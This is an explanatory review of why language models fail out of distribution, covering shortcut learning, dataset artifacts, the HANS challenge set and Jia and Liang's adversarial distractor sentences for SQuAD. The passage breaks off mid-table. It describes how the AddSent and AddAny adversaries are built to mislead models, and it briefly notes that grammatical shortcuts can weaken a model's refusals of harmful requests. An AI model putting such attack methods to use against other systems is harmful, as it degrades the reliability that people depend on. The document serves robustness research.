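# Out-of-distribution brittleness of large language models: shortcuts, adversarial examples and the effect of diverse training data

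## What it means for a language model to fail out of distribution

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to produce new text. Developers judge these models largely by their accuracy on test questions. That accuracy can drop sharply when the questions come from a different source or use different names or wording, even when a person who understands the task would hardly notice the change. Researchers call this drop brittleness. Data is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise.

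These failures are puzzling because they occur in otherwise capable models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that leading systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still struggled with tasks such as counting the objects in an image. The usual explanation for brittleness is that models rely partly on shortcuts, rules that work on data like the training data but fail when conditions change. That is plausible, but other factors can also lower a score. It is also unclear what "different from the training data" means for a model trained on much of the internet.

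### How a language model is made

Training runs in stages, each with its own data. In pretraining, developers feed the model a huge corpus of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity to maximize as the sum over all positions t of log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}). This formula rewards any regularity that improves the prediction, whether or not it reflects why one word follows another.

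Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, that dataset pairs inputs with desired outputs, such as instructions with good responses, or film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative". Much of the older work on shortcuts concerns models fine-tuned for a single labelling task, such as classifying film reviews. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reviews that work, and most of the models in it have fewer than a billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

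In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer.

Prompting happens after training and changes no parameters. The user describes the task in words, sometimes with a few solved examples, and the model continues from there. Researchers call prompting with examples in-context learning. It does not get rid of shortcuts, and *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the concept of shortcut learning to this setting. If every positive review in a prompt mentions the same director, the prompt contains the same misleading cue as a badly collected training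 set.

### Why a matching test set can hide a shortcut

The traditional way to test a model is to shuffle a collection of labelled examples, train on some of them and score the model on the rest. This detects a model that has only memorised the training answers, but little else, because shuffling spreads accidental patterns in the collection evenly across both parts. If a cue happens to predict the answer in the training examples, it will also predict it in the test examples.

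*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of the problem. Its toy example is a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules work on these pictures: judging by shape, judging by location, or counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also work on new pictures from the same source, so testing on such pictures cannot show which rule the network learned. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places.

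Geirhos and colleagues arrange the possible rules as nested sets. Only some rules fit the training data, fewer also pass a test from the same source, and fewer still pass a test from a different source as well. A shortcut is a rule that passes the same-source test but fails the different-source one. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what people wanted the model to learn, and nothing in the star and moon pictures marks shape as the wanted answer. The network did generalize, but it gave wrong answers on the new pictures because the rule it carried over was based on location.

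Older names for shortcut learning include "right for the wrong reasons" and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language. Researchers often call a shortcut a "heuristic" when people can state the rule in words. Geirhos and colleagues drew their examples mainly from image recognition, so tests on text are needed to determine how well their account fits language models.

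### A worked example with film reviews

*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives a real example of a text shortcut. A simple word-counting classifier, trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative, treated the name "Spielberg" as a sign of praise. It weighted the name of Steven Seagal, a martial-arts actor, more heavily against a film than the word "failure".

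Suppose we have 1,000 reviews, half of them favourable. Five hundred mention a certain director, and 450 of those are favourable. Of the 500 that do not mention the director, 450 are unfavourable. A classifier that answers "positive" whenever it finds the director's name and "negative" otherwise gets the following results on three test sets of the same size.

| Test set | Name, praise | Name, criticism | No name, praise | No name, criticism | Accuracy |
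|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same link as in training | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% |
| No link | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Reversed link | 50 | 450 | 450 | 50 | 10% |

Now suppose a second classifier goes by the reviewer's actual opinion, makes some mistakes with irony, and scores 85% on every one of these sets. Anyone choosing between the two by their scores on the matching test set would pick the one that looks for the name. So a same-source test can both hide a shortcut and lead people to choose the classifier that relies on it.

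Real models rarely rely entirely on a shortcut, and partial reliance is harder to spot. A classifier might read the opinion correctly in the 60% of reviews where the wording is plain, and fall back on the name in the other 40%. If the plain reviews are spread evenly, it scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 96%, on the matching set. It scores 80% where the link is gone and 64% where it is reversed. Since 64% is still well above the 50% expected from guessing, a model can score above chance on a reversed test and still be using a shortcut.

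Someone who already suspects a cue can look for the problem without collecting new data. Wang and Culotta divide a test set into the examples where the cue helps and those where it misleads. In the matching set above, the name misleads in only 100 of the 1,000 reviews. The classifier that uses only the name gets all 100 wrong, which can't be seen from its overall accuracy of 90%.

### Spurious correlations, shifts and adversarial examples

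The link between the director's name and praise is a spurious correlation, because finding it in one collection of reviews gives no reason to expect it in another. Wang and Culotta count a word as genuine evidence if, all else being equal, people would expect it to help decide the label. Replacing "Spielberg" with "Kevin" in a sentence about smooth direction leaves the sentence just as favourable, but replacing "refreshing" with "rare" may make it less so.

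Such cues can be less obvious than a famous name. In the review data behind *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020), the word "film" goes with high ratings and the word "movie" with low ones. Even a word with a positive meaning can mislead. *CausalSent* (2025) gives the example of "love", which goes with an 18.4% higher chance that a review is positive in a well-known set of IMDb film reviews. A model that relies on the word could misclassify a negative review that says "I would love to have those two hours back".

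A distribution shift is any difference between the data used in training and the data a model meets later. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) give the usual formal version in their review, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. If x is the input and y is the correct answer, the probability of meeting a given pair is p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), and either factor can change. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, but the correct answer to any given input stays the same. In a label shift, the correct answer to the same input changes. For example, "it doesn't run" is negative in a software review but positive in a mascara review. Brittleness concerns covariate shift, because it is unfair to blame a model for missing a change in the correct answer when the input gives no hint of it.

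The film example shows why a shift that is harmless to someone reading the whole review can greatly reduce the accuracy of a rule based only on the name. Only the inputs differ between the three test sets, and each review's meaning still determines its label. But the chance that a review with the name in it is positive falls from 90% to 50% or 10%, so the rule stops being reliable.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered to make a model fail, while people still get it right. A person who knew about the director shortcut could add the director's name to a scathing review and flip the classifier's answer. Geirhos and colleagues describe such attacks as testing on the worst out-of-distribution data for a particular model. Adversarial accuracy, the score on such inputs, can therefore reveal that a weakness exists without indicating how often a user would run into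 it. Models can also make the opposite error, which researchers call overstability, and keep the same answer after the meaning of the input has changed.

### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

The training data is clear in the case of stars and moons. A language model is trained on several datasets in turn, and researchers use "out of distribution" in at least three senses.

In much of the literature, "out of distribution" means outside the fine-tuning data. For example, a researcher might fine-tune a model on film reviews and test it on reviews of kitchen appliances. The researcher has both datasets and can easily show that they differ. But the pretraining corpus very probably contained plenty of appliance reviews, so a good score may be due more to pretraining than to fine-tuning on film reviews. The same applies when a model trained with reinforcement learning is tested on a task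 unlike those used in that training.

In a stricter sense, an input is out of distribution if it lies outside the pretraining corpus, but this is hard to check. Developers seldom publish the corpus, and Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that none of the 13 companies they scored had adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Such overlap, known as contamination, can make a test measure recall instead of ability. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for experiments whose designers take it for granted that the test data is new to the model. Publishing the corpus does not fully solve the problem. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, worked partly with OLMo2, whose training data is open, but still could not establish whether that data included the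 test sets; searching a corpus of that size was harder than they had expected.

There are ways around the problem, but each has a drawback. Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein (2026), in *LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation*, used code from SAP HANA, a commercial database whose source code is private and therefore absent from public corpora. But private industrial code may also be harder than the public code it is compared with, which would confound novelty with difficulty. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) instead uses a model trained from scratch on short stories written by GPT-4. Those stories should contain almost no spelling mistakes, so a typo is new to the model. However, the model is small, and the results may not hold for large ones.

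The remaining sense is an unfamiliar framing of a familiar task, where the names, wording or format change but the underlying problem doesn't. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys work in which logically equivalent prompts led to different results. Outsiders can compare a model's accuracy on the original and reworded versions without access to its training data, even if they can reach the model only through its maker's service. But a drop in accuracy can be hard to interpret. The model may have memorized the original version, it may depend on a cue that the rewording removed, or the new wording may just be less clear. Having people attempt both versions can help rule out unclear wording.

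### Measuring the loss

The generalization gap is in-distribution accuracy minus out-of-distribution accuracy. The classifier that uses only the director's name has a gap of 40 percentage points where the link is gone and 80 where it is reversed. The classifier that uses the name as a fallback has gaps of 16 and 32 points.

The gap can mislead if the two tests are poorly chosen. If the second test is harder for everyone, a gap will appear even when the model uses no shortcut. The gap can also be small when the model does use one. Reviews from another website by fans of the same director would be out-of-distribution in the fine-tuning sense, but the name rule would still work on them. This is one reason Boglioni and colleagues argue for several OOD tests rather than one. When comparing models, it also matters that a model with higher in-distribution accuracy usually does better on other distributions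 too. Effective robustness is the out-of-distribution accuracy a model has beyond what its in-distribution accuracy would predict.

Geirhos and colleagues say a good OOD test should have a clear distribution shift and a well-defined intended solution, and that most current models should struggle with it. Choosing hard tests is sensible for researchers with limited time who want to find weaknesses, but it biases published tests towards failure, so their results can't be used to estimate how often models fail in general.

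Researchers therefore study the question in several ways. An audit of the film reviews can show that the name predicts praise, which makes a shortcut available, but not that any model uses it. Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on the name by adding it, swapping it, or rewriting the review around it. Reviews from other places and years show what happens under changes that nobody designed, but several things usually change at once, so the cause is hard to identify. Reports of failures in everyday use show which weaknesses matter to people, but with even less control over the cause. Theory can explain why training would lead a model to rely on the name. To find out whether broader data removes that reliance, researchers have to change only the training data and test the resulting models on reviews where the name no longer helps.

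## Shortcuts found in datasets, and tests of whether models use them

An audit of a dataset can show that a shortcut, such as the director's name in the film reviews, is available to a model. Testing whether a model uses it requires examples in which the cue doesn't predict the right answer. Researchers often build a challenge set, a collection of examples in which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

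Much of the early work used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes the hypothesis false, and "neutral" if it does neither. The best-known datasets are SNLI, with about 550,000 pairs, and its successor MultiNLI, with about 425,000. For SNLI, paid online workers read photo captions and wrote three hypotheses for each, one per label. Workers wrote the MultiNLI hypotheses in a similar way, but the premises came from a wider range of sources, including fiction and telephone conversations.

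### Answering from half the input

In a partial-input test, researchers delete part of every example, train a new classifier on what is left, and score it on test examples with the same part removed. For natural language inference, they usually delete the premise and keep the hypothesis. Nobody can tell whether "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts a premise they have not seen. If the hypotheses contained no cues to the label, the classifier would do no better than always guessing the most common label.

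Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) ran this test in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, using a simple program that counts words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MultiNLI correctly. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3% on SNLI and 35.4% on MultiNLI.

They traced the cues, which they called annotation artifacts, to habits that let workers write quickly. A worker who needed a contradiction often added a negation or described someone as asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. For an entailment, the worker might replace "guitar" with "instrument", and for a neutral hypothesis, add a reason or purpose. Some of these habits may come from the workers' instructions, where the sample entailment for two running dogs mentioned "animals outdoors". Length was also a cue, since about half of the hypotheses with twelve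 or more words were neutral.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a small neural network to predict labels from the hypothesis alone on ten datasets. On six of them, it clearly did better than always guessing the most common label. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written on request.

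A high score without the premise does not always mean that the dataset is faulty. In one of the six datasets, the hypotheses have the form "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", and the network scored 86.6%, against 65.4% for always choosing the most common label. Someone who knows what experts and campaigns are could also judge these hypotheses without the premise. In another dataset, software made the false hypotheses by swapping single words, which left many of them ungrammatical, and the network seems to have used the bad grammar to identify them. Telling these cases apart requires reading the examples.

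Language models now write some of this data in place of paid workers, but the cues remain. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers given only the hypothesis also scored well when language models had written the hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on the human-written ones in SNLI, so the models' hypotheses may share cues that differ from those in human writing.

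### Finding the telltale words

To find out which words give the answer away, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label is log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]. Poliak and colleagues counted 108 SNLI hypotheses with the word "sleeping", and 88% of them were contradictions. About a third of all SNLI hypotheses are contradictions, so the ratio is 0.88 / 0.333, or 2.64. With logarithms to base 2, the PMI is 1.40. A word spread evenly over the three labels would have a PMI of 0.

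This measure is unreliable for rare words. "Opposing" occurred only five times in the same count, always in an entailment, so its PMI is log₂ 3, or 1.58, which is higher than that of "sleeping". To correct for this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the count of each word with each label. Doing the same here gives "opposing" 105 entailments out of 305 and lowers its PMI to 0.05. "Sleeping" then has 195 contradictions out of 408 and a PMI of 0.52.

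None of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI appeared in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. The classifier reached 67% accuracy by combining many weak cues, so deleting a few words would not repair the dataset. Removing examples can also create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if one removes every contradiction containing "no", the word then predicts the other two labels.

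### Reading tests and multiple-choice exams

In a reading comprehension test, a model gets a passage and a question about it. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on five such datasets after scrambling either the questions or the passages, so that only the other part was informative. The table shows some of their results as percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD, where it shows F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlap with the right answer.

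| Dataset | Both parts | Question only | Passage only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 | 10 |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 | 10 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 | about 29 |
| CNN news articles | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 | about 4 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 | near 0 |

The first row appears to be the strongest evidence against a dataset, since the model did better without the story, but the result partly reflects how weak that model was. Given the whole input, it scored only 35.0% on missing names, while the stronger model in the second row reached 74.9%. SQuAD, where the model has to select a stretch of the passage as its answer, did well in these tests, although the next section shows that it had other weaknesses.

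The current version of this test shows a model only the answer options of a multiple-choice exam. According to *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026), Balepur and colleagues found in 2024 that language models generally beat random guessing this way. Unlike the classifiers of 2018, these models were not specially trained on the options, so their success needs a different explanation.

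Some of the accuracy that models achieve without seeing the question may be legitimate. If the options are Mars, Venus, Jupiter and the Moon, a sensible guess is that the question asks which one is not a planet. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined models' chains of thought when they were given only the options of school science questions. In some cases the model inferred the missing question. In others it used the fact that one option was more specific than the rest, a flaw in the exam. Similar strategies often appeared when the models were given the question too. The whole item might also have been in a model's training data, in which case the options could be enough to recall the answer. Whatever the reason, if a model scores 60% on a four-option exam and 45% without the questions, the 60% means less than the usual comparison with 25%, the expected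 score from random guessing, would suggest.

Newer benchmarks have the same problem. Some test whether an AI system can read the log of an AI agent's failed multi-step task and identify the step that caused the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) measured how accurately a rule could pick that step from its position alone, without reading the log. For one agent's failures on airline customer-service tasks, such a rule could reach at most 88% accuracy. Position works this well because many failures have no single decisive step. On the benchmark that includes the airline tasks, replaying the run could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. In the rest, the official answer is set by convention, usually as the point where the agent gave up, and choosing the last step is nearly always right. When the researchers scored only the confirmed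 cases, the advantage of using position almost disappeared.

### What a partial-input test can miss

A dataset can contain shortcuts even if models score low on a partial-input test. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by constructing a dataset with an obvious flaw that the test cannot detect. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, and let the pair determine the label. If the premise contains code word A, for example, the label is entailment when the hypothesis contains B, contradiction when it contains F, and neutral when it contains D. The other code words work the same way. Either word alone is compatible with all three labels, so a classifier that sees one sentence has to guess, while one that sees both can score 100% using only the code words.

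They then looked for a natural case in SNLI. A version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone. When they added only the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". A camera does not contradict crying, but children near a camera in the training captions tend to be smiling at it, so "camera" and "crying" together usually meant contradiction.

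Filtering a dataset with partial-input classifiers therefore gives limited protection against shortcuts. Feng and colleagues cite SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose makers chose wrong answers that fooled a set of such classifiers. BERT, a stronger model that used the whole input, solved it easily.

### Whether a model uses the cue

Even when a partial-input test succeeds, a model that sees the whole input might ignore the cue. The classifier in the test has to use the cue because researchers have deleted everything else.

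Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap supports this only indirectly, since the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. The models must also have been using the premise, because a model using only cues in the hypothesis would score far below 72.7% on examples selected because those cues fail.

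*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) tested BERT on a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason, and picks which of two assumptions connects them. For example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do redirect to it. Random guessing gives 50%, people without training average about 80%, and BERT's best run reached 77%.

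That result was suspiciously good, because the task seems to need knowledge that nobody had supplied. Niven and Kao found that when exactly one of the two assumptions contained "not", the one containing it was correct 61% of the time. In its best run, BERT reached 71% when it saw only the assumptions, without the claim or the reason.

Niven and Kao then added a second version of every test example, with the claim negated and the right answer switched. For example, if the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right assumption is that all other search engines redirect to it. Every word in the assumptions now appears equally often in right and wrong answers. A model that ignores the claim will choose the same assumption in both versions and get exactly one right. BERT averaged 50% on this balanced test, and its best run reached 53%. They concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about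 argument comprehension". That seems fair for this task, but the training set had only 1,210 examples, and a model might still learn the skill from more.

Balancing works when the task's structure provides a matching counterpart for each example. A more general approach is to edit one cue and see whether the answer changes. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes this for AI judges that look for the faulty step in an agent's log. The researchers move one cue to another place in the log and leave the actual error where it was, so a change in the judge's answer can only come from the cue.

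*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the process from finding cues to testing whether a classifier uses them. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. The program then checks whether the classifier still leans towards a pattern's usual label on examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. Finally, a language model edits the pattern out of the text while preserving the relation between the example's two sentences. If the classifier's probability for the pattern's usual label reliably falls, the program counts the pattern as used.

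On MultiNLI, this process found ten patterns, including word overlap and negation, which people had already discovered by hand. BERT used nine of them. RoBERTa, which has a similar design but more pretraining, used six, although both were fine-tuned on the same data. One of the stronger patterns, which neither model used, was a premise containing "always" or "every" paired with a hypothesis containing "never" or "no". The odds of the associated label were ten times as high when this pattern was present.

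In each of two film review datasets, the process found ten words that predicted the label. Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test, and BERT depended on none of them when the edits preserved the review's opinion. Most of the tested words express an opinion, so the result does not rule out reliance on a director's name. It also comes from a single training run. It does show that even a strong correlation between a word and the label does not establish that a model uses the word.

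The automated search also finds patterns other than single words. In a set of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, which are reasonable evidence of toxicity. UNMASK found mentions of six of the eight demographic groups that the dataset's makers had marked, and such mentions are not reasonable evidence of toxicity. But it can only find patterns that someone could write as a line of code, which excludes many differences of topic or tone. The edits often remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect may overstate the role of any one of them. An audit found that 94 of 100 edits left the correct label unchanged.

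### HANS and its three heuristics

The best-known challenge set in this field is HANS, from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019). They guessed that a model might do well on MultiNLI without working out what sentences mean, by answering "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. In the dataset, 2,158 examples support this rule and only 261 contradict it.

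HANS covers three versions of the rule, each a special case of the one before. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. The subsequence heuristic requires the words to stand next to each other in the premise in the same order. The constituent heuristic also requires them to form a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. In each pair below, the heuristic wrongly gives "entailment". The last two columns give the accuracy of BERT after fine-tuning on MultiNLI, where it scored 84%. On HANS, which merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, guessing gives 50%.

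| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis | BERT where the heuristic is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

Scores this far below 50% suggest that BERT was following the heuristics. If the sentences had simply been too difficult for it, it would have made mistakes in both directions, but it answered "entailment" almost every time. People also found HANS harder than MultiNLI. Online workers averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well on both kinds of example (75% where the answer was "entailment" and 77% where it was not), so they were probably not following the heuristics.

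BERT's accuracy varied with the type of example. It got 39% right when the premise joined two people with "and" and the hypothesis had one of them act on the other, as in "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It got 0% right when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Other research had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues blamed the fine-tuning data more than the model's design. They argued that MultiNLI has too few examples that would teach a model to apply this knowledge to inference. When they added HANS-like examples to the fine-tuning data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. The section on changing training after pretraining covers this type of repair.

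More pretraining also helped. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, BERT scored about 52% overall on HANS, and RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored about 74% after the same fine-tuning on MultiNLI.

### Larger models on the Shortcut Suite

Later models can do the task from a prompt, without fine-tuning on MultiNLI, so that fine-tuning can't explain their failures on HANS. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight such models on their Shortcut Suite, which combines the three HANS heuristics with three altered versions of MultiNLI. In the negation version, the hypothesis ends with an irrelevant truth such as "and green is not red". The position version adds phrases like "and red is red" five times over at different places, and the style version rewrites the premise in Biblical English.

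The table shows accuracy with a plain prompt. For the HANS heuristics, it includes only the examples where the heuristic is wrong. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on those examples and 33% on the others in the table.

| Model | Unaltered MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Negation | Position | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 54.3 | 67.4 | 70.0 |
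| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 53.1 | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 52.7 |

These models are several generations old, so their scores are little guide to the systems of late 2026, but the table still shows a limit of challenge sets. GPT-4 made no mistakes on the lexical overlap examples, on which BERT had scored 16%, yet it lost 31 points when a hypothesis ended with an irrelevant negation. A challenge set tests only for the heuristic it was designed to detect, so a model with a perfect score on one may still rely on another heuristic.

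The three altered versions are weaker evidence of shortcuts than HANS is. In one example, a sentence about Old Testament quotations ends with "and green is not red". A model may get this example wrong because the ending is odd rather than because it contains the word "not". A control with an equally odd ending but no negation would help to separate the two explanations. The style version depends on automatic rewriting, which could change the meaning of some premises.

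Yuan and colleagues also report that larger models relied on shortcuts more, at least without a chain of thought. The evidence is strongest for prompts that included solved examples. With these prompts, the LLaMA2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 75.3%, 48.5% and 3.6% on the lexical overlap examples where the heuristic is wrong. On the examples where "entailment" was correct, they scored 66.5%, 97.5% and 100%. The largest model was answering "entailment" to nearly everything in HANS, which may reflect a general bias toward that label rather than use of the shortcut. With a plain prompt, the three models scored about the same on lexical overlap.

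Asking for a chain of thought often helped. It raised GPT-4's score on the constituent examples from 80% to 94%, but lowered its score on the subsequence examples from 73.5% to 61.3%.

### Sentence structure tied to topic

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied grammatical patterns that indicate a question's topic, whereas the cues described so far indicate a label. In their opening example, a model correctly answers "Where is Paris located?" with "France". It gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense with a similar grammatical pattern. The model may have learned that questions with this pattern are about geography.

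They describe each sentence by its sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. A pattern is a potential shortcut if it is much more common within one topic than in the data as a whole. This is the same comparison as in PMI, but with grammatical patterns instead of words and topics instead of labels.

In their main experiment, the researchers built the shortcut into the training data. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on about 21,600 statements linking pairs such as a city and its country, with each kind of fact written in its own grammatical pattern. The 13-billion-parameter model then completed 94% of the statements correctly in the usual pattern, but only 40% when the same facts appeared in a pattern from another topic. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters also lost 40 to 50 percentage points. Replacing key words with their opposites made little difference as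 long as the pattern stayed the same, and the largest model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. With random words, its accuracy fell to 13%, so the "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example is more extreme than the typical result.

Because the researchers controlled the fine-tuning data, this experiment shows that models of this size can learn such a shortcut, but not how often ordinary training produces one. To study ordinary training, Shaib and colleagues tested existing models on the sentiment of tweets, using instructions from FlanV2, a public training collection. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with instructions they classed as familiar and 48% with the others. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%, while Llama-4-Maverick stayed at 33%. They also found that the link between structure and topic can make a model less likely to refuse harmful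 requests.

The results on existing models are harder to interpret. Shaib and colleagues did not know which instructions had been paired with which task in a model's training data, so they classed an instruction as familiar for a given tweet if the model answered correctly with the instruction's original wording. This means the model had already failed on the unfamiliar instructions, so lower scores on close variants of them would be expected whatever the cause. Shaib and colleagues also call their findings on GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They did not test any models trained to reason in a chain of thought before answering.

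## Adversarial sentences in reading comprehension

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, did well in the partial-input tests. But a model given both the question and the passage might still just match words between them without working out what either means. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested for this by adding one misleading sentence to each passage. Researchers still use and adapt their test.

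### SQuAD and adversarial accuracy

SQuAD contains 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and each answer is a stretch of the paragraph. Researchers score the answers in two ways. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it is identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit. If P is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference words that appear in the model's answer, then

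F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference answer is "New York" and the model answers "New York City", precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8, while exact match is 0. Many questions have several reference answers, and the model gets its highest F1 score among them. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) set out these rules in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. Researchers average F1 over all questions and usually report it on a scale from 0 to 100.

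Let f be the model, p a passage, q a question, a the right answer and v the F1 score. Over N test items, the ordinary score is (1/N) Σ v((p, q, a), f). Jia and Liang define adversarial accuracy as

Adv(f) = (1/N) Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

Here A is the adversary, a procedure that takes a test item, and sometimes the model too, and returns an altered item. The altered item must be valid, meaning that a person would still judge the listed answer to be correct; otherwise a model could lose points for a correct answer. It must also be close to the original, so that the adversary cannot simply substitute a harder question.

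For images, an adversary can meet both conditions by adding noise too faint for people to see. Text is harder, because changing a single word can change the meaning, and programs in 2017 could not paraphrase reliably. Jia and Liang therefore kept the question and answer unchanged and added a distracting sentence to the end of the passage. The item stays valid as long as the new sentence does not contradict the right answer.

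### How the adversaries work

Their main adversary, AddSent, builds a sentence that resembles the question but is about something else. They illustrate this with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. The program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with words that people use in similar contexts. The result is "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
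2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang sorted answers into 26 types and chose one fake answer for each. In this case it is "Central Park".
3. Using about 50 handwritten grammar rules, it turns the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five online workers each correct the sentence independently. Three others then reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

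This leaves up to five sentences. AddSent tries each one on the model and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random, so it needs no access to the model.

AddAny does not require the adversarial sentence to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the ten positions in random order, several times. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word in the question, and keeps whichever lowers the model's expected F1 score most. Calculating that score requires the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. The search ends once the model's preferred answer shares no words with the correct one. AddCommon works the same way but tries only common words.

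### How far the scores fell

Jia and Liang developed the adversaries on four systems, the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, two neural networks published in 2016. They then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve more published models. The table gives average F1 scores on 1,000 SQuAD questions.

| Passages | Four main models | All sixteen models | People |
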